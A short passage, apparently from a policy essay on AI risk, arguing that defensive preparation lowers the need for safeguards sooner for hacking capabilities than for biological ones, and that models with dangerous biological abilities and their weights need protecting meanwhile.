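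Preparation can reduce the need for a floor sooner for hacking than for biological weapons. A government can fund software repairs this year and see results within months. Vaccines, protective equipment and early detection of new diseases take much longer to build up, and even a prepared country could lose many people before these defences worked. Until they exist, the other measures have to keep models with dangerous biological abilities out of public hands, and the weights of any closed model with those abilities need protection against theft.
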